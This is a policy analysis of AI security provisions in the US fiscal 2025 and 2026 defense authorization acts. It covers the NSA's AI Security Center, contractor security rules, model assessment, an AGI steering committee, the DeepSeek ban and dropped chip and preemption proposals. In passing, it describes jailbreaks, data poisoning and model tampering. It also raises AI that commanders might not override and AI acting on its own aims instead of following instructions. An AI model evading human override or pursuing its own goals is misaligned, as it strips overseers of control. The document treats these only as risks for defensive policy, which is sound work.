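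The test bed was the most ambitious part of the Senate's plan. Outside researchers often cannot examine a company's most advanced models closely, and companies worry that access will expose trade secrets. Under section 505, companies could volunteer their models for study in the NSA's secure environment, and the director could offer them contractual incentives. Researchers could publish their findings, except for classified information or the companies' proprietary information. Other federal agencies could use the test bed if they covered the cost.

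ETO AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504 ("Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center")* shows that Congress kept the 90-day deadline, which fell on March 23, 2025, the guidance and the promotion of secure AI in the enacted version. Congress dropped the test bed, the access to private models and the work with the AI Safety Institute. The director can still give the center "such other functions" as he or she thinks appropriate, so the NSA could run a test bed but does not have to.

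The negotiators also allowed the NSA director to close the center from December 23, 2027, three years after the act became law. At least six months before closing it, the director must send the intelligence committees a report that explains why and covers the center's effectiveness and the resources involved. To close it on the first possible day, the director would have to submit the report by June 23, 2027.

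The official account of these changes is in the explanatory statement for the act's intelligence division, not in the armed services committees' statement. Section 6003 of the act provides for this separate statement, which the chairs of the two intelligence committees put into the Congressional Record.

The Senate text required the NSA to use computing resources provided under President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI for the subsidized test bed. By December, President-elect Trump had promised to repeal that order, and this is probably one reason the negotiators cut the test bed. It would also have cost money and required staff, and the House had never asked for it. These reasons don't explain why the negotiators removed the duty to coordinate with the AI Safety Institute, which would have cost very little. They may not have wanted to mention in law an institute whose future was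 uncertain.

Even the surviving text had less effect than its title implies. The NSA had set up the center in September 2023, GeneOnline reported, and the center had published unclassified guidance before Congress acted. Section 6504 mainly requires the agency to keep the center open for three years. It sets no budget, and because most intelligence spending is classified, outsiders cannot easily tell how much money the center receives.

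MLex's *Senator Warner lauds US funding to fight cyber, AI threats* (2024), which summarizes Warner's statement praising the result, credits the law with developing the center "to advance AI security research". That description fits his committee's original text better, because Congress removed the center's research role. A year later, Congress amended the section in the fiscal 2026 act to give the center more work.

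### The reporting channel that Congress dropped

The enacted division also leaves out section 504 of the Senate bill, according to the contents list published in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025). Sections 501, 502, 503 and 505 became sections 6501 to 6504, in the same order.

Section 504 would have given the president 180 days to issue procedures for telling the government about dangers involving AI. ETO AGORA's *Intelligence Authorization Act FY 2025, Title V, Section 504* (2024) shows that the procedures would have served AI companies, suppliers of large-scale computing, commercial users and independent researchers. The dangers included AI systems that help people write malicious software, signs of tampering with a model or its training data, and the use of AI to design toxic molecules or pathogens. The government would also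 have held briefings to warn companies about foreign attempts to exploit their systems.

The procedures in section 504 were meant to make reporting easier and did not require anyone to report. For example, a cloud company that noticed a customer using an AI model to redesign a virus would have known which agency to call and how. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4443, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024) describes the purpose as sharing information about threats "emanating from, or directed at" AI systems.

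This was the AI provision in that year's negotiations that came closest to concerns about catastrophic misuse, and it would have required little of companies. But it would have affected many agencies outside the intelligence community, and the bill provided for a briefing to both chambers' homeland security committees as well as the intelligence committees. That gave more people a reason to object or ask for more time.

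### Section 225 and the cyber exercises

The Center for AI Policy describes section 225 accurately. The section adds to the duties of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Governing Council, a group of Pentagon officials that oversees the department's work on data and AI. Senators Joe Manchin and Mike Rounds proposed the council in an October 2023 bill that they hoped to put into that year's defense act, according to Akin Gump's *Sens. Joe Manchin (D-WV) and Mike Rounds (R-SD) Introduce Legislation* (2023). Congress created the council in the fiscal 2024 act.

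Section 225 requires the council to identify and assess AI models "that could pose a national security risk if accessed by an adversary" (ETO AGORA, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 225*). The council must also develop strategies to prevent hostile countries from getting unauthorized access to "potent" models, and recommend new laws or administrative action to Congress and other agencies. The provision came from the Senate committee's draft and had no House counterpart, according to the National Law Review's *Key Provisions on Artificial Intelligence in Fiscal Year 2025 NDAA* (2025). It probably met little resistance because it created no new office and gave the Pentagon no power over private companies.

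GovCIO's *Congress Prioritizes AI, Modernization in Defense Funding Bill* calls the council's wider role a step toward AI governance, but it is a small step. Congress did not define "potent", set a deadline or require a report, so the council could comply slowly and out of public view. The duty to prevent "unauthorized" access is also a poor fit for open-weight models, which their developers publish for anyone to download. By the time the council identified such a model as dangerous, people could already have copies.

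If the council concluded that a private company's model was a likely target for theft, it could develop a strategy and recommend action, but Section 225 does not let it order the company to improve its security.

Section 1504 requires the Pentagon to run a program of tabletop exercises on cyberattacks, in which officials and defense contractors talk through their response to an imagined attack. The department must also prepare exercise packages that contractors can use on their own. The Center for AI Policy includes this among the act's AI safety achievements because it "hopes and expects" that the exercises will cover malicious AI tools. They may well do so, since attackers were already using AI. But the Senate committee's summary of the program doesn't mention AI, and ETO leaves the section off its list, so Section 1504 is better counted as a cybersecurity provision.

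ETO's list includes some smaller provisions on AI risk that the Center for AI Policy left out. Section 1069 requires biodefense reviews that consider, among other things, how to protect against biological attacks that use AI. Section 1515 orders an evaluation of ways to protect the Pentagon's mobile devices, including from phishing messages written with AI. Most of the other sections on the list are about using AI, training people to use it or buying the equipment to run it.

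### The year-end package

While the four leaders finished the defense text, House Speaker Mike Johnson and Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer were working on a separate deal to add AI legislation to a must-pass bill. The lame-duck period, between the November election and the new Congress in January, was the last chance to pass these AI bills. The National Law Review described the NDAA as the expected final vehicle for them. Axios reported on the weekend the defense text was released that the deal "didn't materialize".

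The CREATE AI Act was among the bills left out of the fiscal 2025 act. It would have written into law the National AI Research Resource, a shared supply of computing power, data and software for researchers who cannot afford their own. American Action Forum's *AI Legislation Tracker* describes a plan with several layers of oversight, including a steering committee and the congressional committees responsible for the National Science Foundation. The bill did not directly provide funding. A renewal of the National Quantum Initiative Act, which supports research on quantum technology, failed at the same time.

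Other supporters wanted legal authority for the AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department had created it in late 2023 without an act of Congress, so a later administration could rename it, change its purpose or close it. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. A later bill would establish the center by law under its new name, giving it the authority that the institute failed to get in 2024.

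The Senate Commerce Committee formally reported a third bill, *To provide a framework for artificial intelligence innovation and accountability* (U.S. Congress, 2024), on December 18, the day the Senate passed the defense act. By then it was too late to add the bill to the act, and it expired with the Congress two weeks later. It is not clear that Johnson and Schumer ever considered it for their package.

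Axios gave no reason for the collapse, but the most plausible one is the election. Republicans had won the presidency and the Senate, and by waiting until January they could write AI legislation without Schumer's agreement. Trump's promise to repeal Biden's executive order also made it risky for Republicans to support institutions connected with that order.

The fiscal 2025 act included some civilian technology measures. Congress authorized up to $500 million for Regional Tech Hubs, a program to build technology industries outside the main centers, and more than $3 billion to replace Chinese equipment in American telecommunications networks. It left out the CREATE AI Act and the quantum bill. Opposition to regulating AI companies does not fully explain this, since neither bill would have regulated them. Leaders had room for a few outside measures, but apparently they were not prepared to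 argue over these two in December.

### The Romney–Reed proposal

Senators Mitt Romney and Jack Reed, with two colleagues, had published a more demanding plan in April 2024. They wanted federal oversight of the most advanced models to reduce the risk that someone would use them to build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or carry out major cyberattacks. They introduced the plan as a bill, S. 5616, on December 19, 2024, one day after the Senate passed the defense act. The bill itself came too late for the fiscal 2025 negotiations, and ETO's list of AI provisions includes nothing like it.

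Reed was one of the four people who wrote the merged defense text, so lack of access does not explain why the plan failed. The plan could have lost the defense bill votes, and it needed the consent of committees outside defense. Romney was retiring, and the AI bill expired when the Congress ended on January 3, 2025.

### Two verdicts

The Center for AI Policy called the act a "valuable yet incomplete accomplishment". ML Strategies, a consulting firm affiliated with the law firm Mintz, judged that the AI provisions do not substantially regulate the use of AI. Mintz (2024) said they direct defense agencies to adopt AI for strategic and operational purposes.

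The two verdicts differ because the Center for AI Policy was looking for any new work on AI safety inside the government, while ML Strategies was looking for rules that would affect its clients. Even by the first group's standard, "valuable" is generous. Only one of the four provisions it praised set a fixed deadline for an AI-specific task, and that task was to establish a center that the NSA had already opened.

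The group's criticism of what the act left out was better supported. It observed that the act was aimed at enemies who use AI, and asked Congress to deal next with the "inherent risks posed by malfunctioning AI". For fiscal 2026 it wanted testing standards for the AI systems the Pentagon buys, so that careful companies would not lose contracts to careless ones. It also asked for research into how AI targeting systems reach their recommendations, and for more in-house experts so that the department would not have to rely on vendors to evaluate their own products. Finally, it wanted the Pentagon to consider whether giving AI military goals, including killing people, could make it more likely to act on its own aims instead of following instructions. All of these requests fell within the armed services committees' jurisdiction.

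## The AI security provisions kept in the fiscal 2026 act

The Center for AI Policy had asked Congress for testing standards for the AI systems that the Pentagon buys, and Congress partly met this request in the fiscal 2026 act. The act, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to write security rules for companies that supply it with AI, develop a common method for assessing AI models, and form a committee of senior officials on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. It also directs the National Security Agency (NSA) to advise on how to keep foreign governments from stealing advanced AI.

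These sections are a small part of the act's AI content. ETO's *AGORA AI Governance Tracker Roundup 4* counts 37 AI-related sections, more than the nearly two dozen that Basumallik and colleagues found, probably because ETO used a broader definition. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare, describes many of the other sections, which promote using AI for vehicle maintenance, financial auditing and logistics.

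### Where the provisions came from

The AGI committee has the clearest history. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that works on AI policy, traces it to section 235 of the House bill and section 1626 of the Senate bill, and reports that the final version took ideas from both. Kraus quotes an earlier version of the bill that described AGI as AI with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". Congress later removed that definition, and the enacted text uses the term several times without defining it.

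GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*, a guide for government contractors, is the best clue to where the other sections came from. It labels some of the final provisions "new", including section 6601, the NSA guidance, but not sections 1513, 1532, 1533 or 1535. Section 1535 had been in both chambers' bills, so the other unlabeled sections probably had a forerunner in at least one chamber's bill.

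The Senate is the more likely source of section 1513 of the act, on contractors, and section 1533, on assessing models. A subcommittee draft from the House Armed Services Committee has an AI section with almost the same title as section 1512, on the security of the Pentagon's own AI, but none with a title like those of the other two. House members could still have added them after the subcommittee finished. It is less clear what the negotiators changed in those two sections. The joint explanatory statement for S. 1071, the Senate bill that carried the final text, is the place to check, and the Congressional Research Service places it in the Congressional Record of December 10, 2025.

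Section 6601 is in the intelligence committees' division of the act, which would explain why GovWin counted it as new to the defense bill. The Senate Intelligence Committee's explanatory statement for the division does not discuss the section.

| Section | Likely origin | Who must act | Companies it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1513, contractor security | Senate defense bill | Secretary of defense | Those that develop, deploy, store or host AI under an agreement with the Pentagon |
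| 1532, DeepSeek ban | At least one chamber's defense bill | Secretary of defense and contractors | Pentagon contractors |
| 1533, model assessment | Senate defense bill | Secretary of defense and a new team | None directly |
| 1535, AGI committee | Both defense bills | Deputy secretary of defense and other senior officials | None |
| 6601, guidance against theft | Intelligence committees | Director of the NSA | None |

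### Section 1513: security rules for contractors

Section 1512 orders a policy on dangers to AI systems used within the Pentagon, including jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Section 1513 extends the effort to suppliers by ordering the secretary of defense to write a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI that the department acquires. Ferraro, in *CMMC for AI*, an article from the law firm Crowell & Moring, calls this framework "an important first" for the annual defense law. The full text of the section is in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025).

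The framework has to address several ways in which someone could steal or corrupt an AI system:

- insider threats, such as an engineer who copies a model for a foreign government
- data poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading material in the data a model learns from
- tampering, for example to make a model overlook one kind of enemy vehicle
- theft or accidental exposure of a model or its data

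It must also deal with staff training, counterfeit parts, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. The protection covers the finished product as well as the source code, the training data, the software developers use to evaluate the system, and the model's weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who has them can run a copy of the model without paying to train it.

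Congress wanted the strictness of the rules to depend on how much harm theft or tampering would do. The Pentagon must prioritize the most capable systems, which skilled attackers are most likely to want. The top tier of requirements must provide protection similar to that of the government's national security systems. A company that supplies a tool for sorting invoices should face much lighter rules than one that supplies a frontier model.

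The Pentagon must build as far as possible on rules that contractors already know, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, a program for checking contractors' cyber defenses. This should save work for the Pentagon and its contractors, but the program mainly protects the government's sensitive information on contractors' networks. Weights usually belong to the company, and attackers may want them even if it holds no government secrets, so the Pentagon will have to add new requirements for them.

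To make the standards binding, the secretary must amend the Pentagon's purchasing regulations "or take other similar action". Until then, section 1513 places no new duty on any company. Congress set a deadline for a progress update, but not for the framework or the rule change.

The secretary also has to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the benefit of reducing security risks. For example, the Pentagon might consider a rule that two of a developer's employees must be present whenever the weights of its best model are opened. This would make it harder for an insider to steal the model, but each update might reach troops several days later. Congress did not say which consideration should take priority, so a secretary who cares most about speed could reject the rule and still comply, as long as he had considered both.

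Basumallik and colleagues think Congress was at least as worried about security risks as about delay, but they expect Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's department to favor speed, given his January 2026 strategy memo. They want Congress to check that the department's analysis is rigorous. Kraus is more hopeful about security. He notes that Hegseth's account of "responsible AI" includes AI "employed securely", and says the Pentagon and Congress seem to agree on cybersecurity.

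These readings are compatible because Hegseth can want secure models and still refuse a rule that delays them. He is most likely to refuse in the top tier, where protection costs the most. President Trump's order to bring in the most advanced models quickly and from several vendors adds to the pressure against strict rules, which could leave the Pentagon with fewer willing vendors.

### Section 6601: guidance against theft by foreign states

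Section 6601 of the act amends the previous year's section on the NSA's AI Security Center. The center must now develop guidance on defending AI from theft by hostile states, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025). The NSA's director must identify weaknesses that such states could exploit for theft or sabotage, and ways to detect an attack and recover from it.

The director must also identify which parts of the supply chain or development process would help a rival country make progress if it gained access to them. This could lead the NSA to look well beyond model weights. A government that stole a company's training notes might find them useful for longer than a copy of one model, which will soon be out of date.

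The guidance imposes no duty on companies. The director "may" work with companies and researchers who volunteer, and may lend them computing resources but does not have to. This restores a little of the research test bed that negotiators cut a year earlier.

Congress set no deadline for the guidance. The director must publish it, may update it, and can choose between classified and unclassified versions. A classified version might include better information about how foreign spies operate, but a small AI company whose staff lack security clearances could not read it.

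A separate House bill, H.R. 3919, would have had the same center write an "AI Security Playbook" on preventing theft, according to Congress Docket, a site that summarizes legislation. Section 6601 may have been based on this bill. The bill covered AI systems that would pose a grave threat to national security in the wrong hands because of abilities such as matching human experts on chemical or biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, or improving themselves. Congress left this list out of section 6601, which refers only to "advanced" AI. Under this broader wording, the NSA can advise on protecting a model without first proving that it is dangerous, but the agency also has less reason to concentrate on the models whose theft would do the most harm.

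Section 6601 is most likely to affect companies through section 1513, which requires the Pentagon to draw on existing cybersecurity documents when it writes its rules for contractors. If the NSA publishes good guidance in time, the Pentagon could turn parts of it into contract terms.

### Section 1533: assessing the Pentagon's AI

Section 1533 requires the secretary to set up a cross-functional team to design a standard way of assessing AI models. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer leads the team. Its members come from the military services, the combatant commands and the department's offices for research, information technology and purchasing.

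AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) lists what the assessment framework must include: performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements, rules for documenting how a model was developed, and compliance with ethical principles. The team must also write guidelines for models the Pentagon is considering and a process for approving particular uses. Congress let the team decide how demanding the standards would be, including how reliable a model must be.

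Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) connects Section 1533 to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which directed several agencies, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the AI Safety Institute), to refine the Pentagon's framework for responsible AI and to issue a standard on AI assurance for the intelligence agencies. Section 1533 requires procedures for using other agencies' assessments, so the Pentagon could rely on the center's tests of frontier models instead of repeating them.

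The secretary must use the finished framework to assess every "major" AI system in the department. A system is major only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It is part of an important information system, or materially affects how one works. The information system must either be in the government's high-impact category or be one whose compromise would seriously harm the department's operations, its assets or individuals.
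- At least 500 people in the department use it each year.
- It supports military operations, training or planning, or the department's other functions, such as personnel management.

Congress excluded systems that the department uses solely for research, development, testing or evaluation and has not deployed for operations.

If 4,000 supply officers used an AI program to decide which air bases receive scarce spare parts, the Pentagon would have to assess it because it would have more than 500 users and support military operations. If the program sent its decisions straight to the inventory system, an enemy who corrupted it could ground aircraft by sending the parts to the wrong places.

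A program that recommends targets for air strikes to 60 intelligence analysts at one command could mistake an apartment building for a weapons depot. The analysts might fail to notice, and civilians could die. Such a program supports military operations and is part of a system whose compromise would do serious harm, but Section 1533 doesn't require the Pentagon to assess it because it has fewer than 500 users.

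The number of users is a reasonable guide to how much an office program matters, but a poor guide to how dangerous an AI system is, because it leaves out the people the system affects. Twenty clerks could run an AI program that screens the records of every soldier in the Army, and the program would still fall below the law's threshold. The problem will grow as AI does more by itself, because a system that needs less supervision also needs fewer users.

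Basumallik and colleagues make a similar criticism and add that the exclusions may leave out the Pentagon's most advanced work, because some of its most powerful systems might be open to only a few people or still be in research. They want Congress to ask how the department will assess these systems and perhaps to require standards for them in a later act. The research exclusion is easier to defend than the user threshold because it ends once the department deploys a system. Researchers are also supposed to test prototypes, although an experimental cyberattack program could cause damage before anyone formally deployed it.

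The team's framework and guidelines narrow the gap because they apply to AI models in general. Only the compulsory assessment is limited to major systems. If the same commercial model ran both the spare-parts program and the targeting program, the Pentagon would learn something about it from assessing the first. But a model that reliably sorts requests for parts may still be bad at recognizing a depot. Congress told the team to base the level of assessment on the risk of each use, which makes a threshold based on the number of users harder to justify.

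Congress also did not specify what happens if a major system does badly. In section 1544 of the fiscal 2024 act, it told the Pentagon to stop using technology that failed its responsible-AI process until the technology was fixed. Section 1533 has no equivalent. The team could create one when it writes its rules for approving uses, but it also has to help the department develop and buy AI rapidly. Kraus warns that the result may focus less on safety than the law's wording suggests. Hegseth's strategy treats risk "as if we were at war", and he has set up a "Barrier Removal Board" to target anything that slows AI down.

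Sections 6602 and 6603 give the intelligence agencies similar duties. Each agency must track how well its AI performs, including its safety, fairness and lawfulness, and the agencies need testing standards for common uses. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* calls this "threadbare" compared with the Biden White House's 2024 guidance, which named specific risks that agencies had to reduce. The Senate Intelligence Committee's explanatory statement says that, in the two intelligence committees' view, tracking should at least include tests in real-world conditions, available information on where training data came from, and conditions for retraining a system or taking it out of service. Those details are not in the law, so a future director could more easily set them aside.

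### Section 1535: a committee on artificial general intelligence

Section 1535 creates the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, co-chaired by the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Other members listed in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) include the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps, Space Force and National Guard Bureau, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, and the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and the budget.

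The list omits the under secretary for policy, who has to approve autonomous weapons, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The secretary can add both and would have good reason to, because the committee has to propose limits on what AI may decide.

Its main task is to write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI "more advanced than any existing" systems, including AI that approaches or reaches AGI. It must forecast how such AI could develop, looking at AI agents, new chip designs, computing infrastructure and neuromorphic computing, which imitates the structure of the brain. It must assess whether hostile countries are pursuing AGI and suggest defenses. It must also consider how relying on advanced AI would affect commanders' authority, and whether people could still override the AI.

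This is probably the closest Congress has come to telling the Pentagon to plan for AI that its commanders might not be able to control. But the guardrails the committee must describe need to keep "appropriate human decision making" only "to the extent practical". In a war against an enemy with faster automated weapons, officers could argue that human decisions were no longer practical, and the committee would have to decide whether to accept this.

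The act does not define AGI, so the committee can choose its own definition. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used IBM's, under which AGI could match or exceed human abilities "across any task". The definition that Congress removed required only the potential to do "most" cognitive tasks. An AI system that could plan a military campaign and write software but could not understand an unfamiliar machine from a photograph might count as AGI under the removed definition but not under IBM's.

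Leaving AGI undefined avoided an argument over what counts as AGI, and a definition written in 2025 might have become outdated. The lack of a definition also makes the committee's conclusions harder to check. If the committee reports that AGI is many years away, a member of Congress needs to know which definition it used. The definition matters less for the committee's basic duty, which covers any AI more advanced than existing systems. But "existing" could mean available when the act passed or when the committee finishes its work, and new frontier models come out many times a year.

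Basumallik and colleagues think the committee could force the Pentagon to plan for AGI, which more immediate concerns would otherwise crowd out. They point out that the department has used similar committees to make progress on software and autonomous systems. But the members already have demanding jobs, and Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own. The members might send subordinates, who could write an acceptable report and leave the hard disagreements unresolved. The committee has to meet only once every three months, so it could hold just three or four meetings before its report is due.

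The report may be the committee's most useful product. The deputy secretary must publish the unclassified part, so outside researchers will be able to compare the committee's forecasts with what happens. Section 1061's notices about autonomous weapons, by contrast, go only to Congress. The committee can recommend limits on AI, but section 1535 gives it no power to stop a program, and its authority expires at the end of 2027.

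### The DeepSeek ban

Section 1532 requires the Pentagon to remove from its systems and devices AI made by DeepSeek or by companies connected with its parent, the Chinese investment firm High Flyer. It also bars contractors from using this AI when working on Pentagon contracts. Section 6604 separately bans DeepSeek's application from the intelligence agencies' national security systems, as Kraus explains.

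The secretary only has to "consider" excluding other AI companies linked to China and other adversary countries, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532*. He may also grant waivers for research, testing, military operations or "mission critical functions", which together cover most reasons the Pentagon might want one. A contractor can still use DeepSeek for its civilian customers. The law bans AI "developed by" DeepSeek but doesn't mention models that others build from it, so it is unclear how the ban applies to an American company that downloads a DeepSeek model, retrains it and sells it under another name.

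### Americans for Responsible Innovation's claims

Americans for Responsible Innovation says it "directly advocated" for section 1513, helped keep section 1533 in the bill during the House–Senate negotiations, and "helped shape" both chambers' versions of section 1535.

The group claims only to have advocated for section 1513, which is easy to believe because the provision could have passed anyway. Its claim about section 1533 is harder to assess, since it implies that the section was at risk of being removed, and the group does not say who wanted to remove it or whom it persuaded. A dated proposal from the group with wording that later appeared in both bills would be good evidence for its claim about section 1535. The group correctly says that the final text covers AGI forecasts and adversaries' progress, but it wrongly describes the secretary of defense as leading the committee. Congress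 told the secretary to set up the committee and named two other officials to run it.

Other groups wanted the same things. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to President Trump, lists the steering committee among its priorities in the act. Apollo Research, which tests advanced AI models for dangerous behavior, calls the subject of section 1533 one of its focus areas and had published recommendations on testing AI for national security earlier in 2025. Support from groups with such different politics probably helped both provisions and makes it hard to credit any one group with the result.

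### Can the Pentagon change the industry by what it buys?

These sections affect private AI developers mainly through contracts. *AI Supply Chain and Security*, an analysis by the law firm Freshfields, predicts that the Pentagon's rules will shape the market for military AI much as earlier cybersecurity rules shaped defense contracting. Some contractors invested early in systems that complied with those rules and gained an advantage over their competitors, while others accepted the rules without learning what they required. Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly argues that section 1513 will give vendors a commercial reason to design their products securely from the start.

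Another reason to expect effects outside the defense market is that a developer may sell the same model to the Pentagon and to the public. If the Pentagon requires the weights to be protected, the developer would have to protect both copies, because a spy could otherwise take an identical copy from the servers that run the public version. Vetting only some of its engineers would also be awkward if all of them can reach the same files. Several leading developers have reason to care about this, since the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, which Kraus describes, already uses models from companies such as Google and xAI.

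But Freshfields' comparison also supports the opposite view. Security rules for defense work could give compliant companies an edge only if other companies lacked such security, and many of those could presumably do without it because they sold mostly to civilians. The earlier rules changed defense contractors more than they changed the software industry. An AI developer could likewise build a separate version for the Pentagon, keep it in a secure facility and run its public business as before. Section 1513 makes this easier by calling for rules "narrowly tailored" to the particular AI a contractor supplies.

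A company can also decline to sell to the Pentagon, whose business may be worth less to a large AI developer than the freedom to release products quickly. The department also needs good models, which limits how much it can demand. A developer that reaches the Pentagon only through another company's cloud service might argue that section 1513 does not apply to it, because the law covers companies that have their own agreement with the department. The Pentagon could prevent this by requiring its contractors to pass the rules on to their suppliers, as defense contracts often do.

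Section 1513 is therefore likely to work best for protecting model weights, at companies that sell the Pentagon the same models they sell to everyone else. It is much weaker for models that a company develops and uses only internally, because it does not cover a model the Pentagon never acquires, even if that model is the company's most capable and the one foreign spies most want.

The framework required by Section 1533 must include requirements for documenting how developers build their models, so a company that wants the Pentagon's business may have to explain its training and testing in more detail than it tells the public. That would give a company that had done little testing a reason to do more. But Congress did not require the Pentagon to publish what it learns, so other customers might never find out that a model had performed badly.

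Elsewhere, the act binds private parties directly. Its controls on American investment in Chinese technology apply even to investors who have never signed a defense contract, though they do not govern how developers make AI safe. The act authorized $150 million a year for two years to carry out these controls. According to Kraus, that is about nine times the yearly amount the Treasury had requested for such a program in early 2024.

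Suppose a company is about to release a model that can explain to an amateur how to make a virus more contagious. If the company also sells the model to the Pentagon, rules under section 1513 could require it to protect the weights from theft. The Pentagon might test the model before using it. None of these sections would require the company to test for this ability before releasing the model to the public, or to withhold the model if tests found it.

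## Chip sales and state AI laws: two proposals dropped from the fiscal 2026 act

The security sections of the fiscal 2026 act affect AI companies mainly through Pentagon contracts. In December 2025, negotiators dropped two other proposals that would have affected the industry directly. The GAIN AI Act, which the Senate had passed as part of its defense bill, would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. The second proposal, preemption, would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws. It was in neither chamber's bill, but President Trump and the House majority leader wanted it.

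### How GAIN would have worked

GAIN stands for Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence. Developers train frontier AI on many thousands of specialized chips, and Nvidia designs most of them. An American company already needed a license from the Commerce Department to export the more powerful ones to China, and officials decided each application mainly on national security grounds. GAIN would have added a test about American customers. To get a license for China or another "country of concern", the seller would first have had to certify that:

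- American buyers had the first chance to buy the chips
- it had no backlog of American orders for them
- the export would not delay American orders
- the foreign customer was not getting a better price or better terms

Suppose a chipmaker expects to have 10,000 chips ready in March and a Chinese cloud company wants all of them. An American startup has been waiting since January for 2,000 of the same chips. The chipmaker can't truthfully certify that it has no backlog, so it can't get the license until it has filled the startup's order. If no American company wants the chips, the application goes on to the usual security review and may succeed.

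GAIN therefore gave American buyers priority but did not ban any sale outright. The condition applied only to sales to China and other countries of concern, so MeriTalk's description of it as making manufacturers sell to American companies "before selling abroad" is too broad.

### The argument over the queue

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, led the effort, and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, supported it. Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* lists Microsoft and Americans for Responsible Innovation among the effort's backers, and Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip industry's trade group, among its opponents.

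Supporters argued that advanced chips were scarce, so each one sold to China was one that an American company, university or startup could not use. Because computing power largely determines who can build the most capable models, they thought the United States was giving up part of its lead for the sake of one company's sales. Microsoft also had a commercial reason to agree, since it buys huge numbers of chips for its data centers and would have had priority over Chinese buyers.

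Nvidia replied that the bill was unnecessary because the company did not make American customers wait in order to serve foreign ones. Nvidia also warned that the rule would reduce competition. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters at the Capitol in late 2025 that the bill would hurt the United States.

If Nvidia was right that no American customers were waiting for chips, the certification would have required little more than paperwork. The word "backlog" gave the company a better argument. Large customers order chips many months ahead, so a successful chipmaker nearly always has unfilled American orders, even when every customer is getting its chips on the agreed date. Read strictly, the rule could have blocked all sales to China for as long as the AI boom lasted. Some supporters would have welcomed that, but a senator who voted for fair treatment of American startups might not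 have realized that the bill could work as an export ban.

### Why the investment limits stayed in

The negotiators dropped GAIN but kept Senator John Cornyn's limits on American investment in Chinese technology, the FIGHT China Act. Nextgov/FCW reported that both measures were in the Senate's bill and neither was in the House's, so GAIN's absence from the House bill does not by itself explain why it was dropped. In the week the negotiators finished the text, one of the outlet's sources said "maybe GAIN is dead" but was confident about the investment limits, which had strong support among lawmakers.

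Congress had been debating the investment limits since 2023, which gave the House chairmen who had initially disagreed time to settle on terms. The Treasury was also already running a narrower program under an order from President Biden, so investors had begun to adapt. GAIN, by contrast, was new in 2025, and no agency had tried anything like it.

The opposition also differed, because the costs of the investment limits are spread over many funds and companies, while GAIN threatened the Chinese business of one very rich company with access to the president. According to *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين*, an article in the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah, Nvidia led a lobbying campaign to keep GAIN out of the defense bill, with the White House's support. Banks later said that Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists against him. The White House's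 support probably mattered more than the money. House Republicans had not voted for GAIN, so they gave up nothing by siding with the president.

The act left out the chip proposal Warren had supported, but she praised the negotiators for keeping the limits on American investment in Chinese AI. She called those limits an important step toward keeping the most sensitive technology in America.

### The Senate's 99–1 vote

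Congress first considered overriding state AI laws in 2025 through a different must-pass bill, the tax and spending package that Trump called the One Big Beautiful Bill. Republicans were passing it under budget rules that need only a simple majority in the Senate but require each provision to affect federal spending or revenue. A plain ban on state laws would have had trouble meeting that test. The Senate's version therefore would have withheld federal broadband funding from states that enforced their AI laws during a ten-year moratorium, according to Adams (2025) in *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA*.

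Senators voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium, but the idea had more support than that margin suggests. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had championed the moratorium but voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed and he could see that he would lose. Only one senator was willing to vote for the moratorium once its defeat was certain, but the vote didn't measure how many would have supported a shorter or narrower version.

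Much of the resistance came from Republicans, including Senators Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, members of the House Freedom Caucus, and Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. Dozens of state attorneys general had written to Congress in May to oppose the moratorium.

### The November attempt

Supporters of preemption tried again with the defense bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported on November 19, 2025, that Republicans were circulating new language. Cruz and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise led the effort, and the White House supported it. Both chambers had already passed defense bills that didn't mention preemption, so party leaders would have had to insert the clause late.

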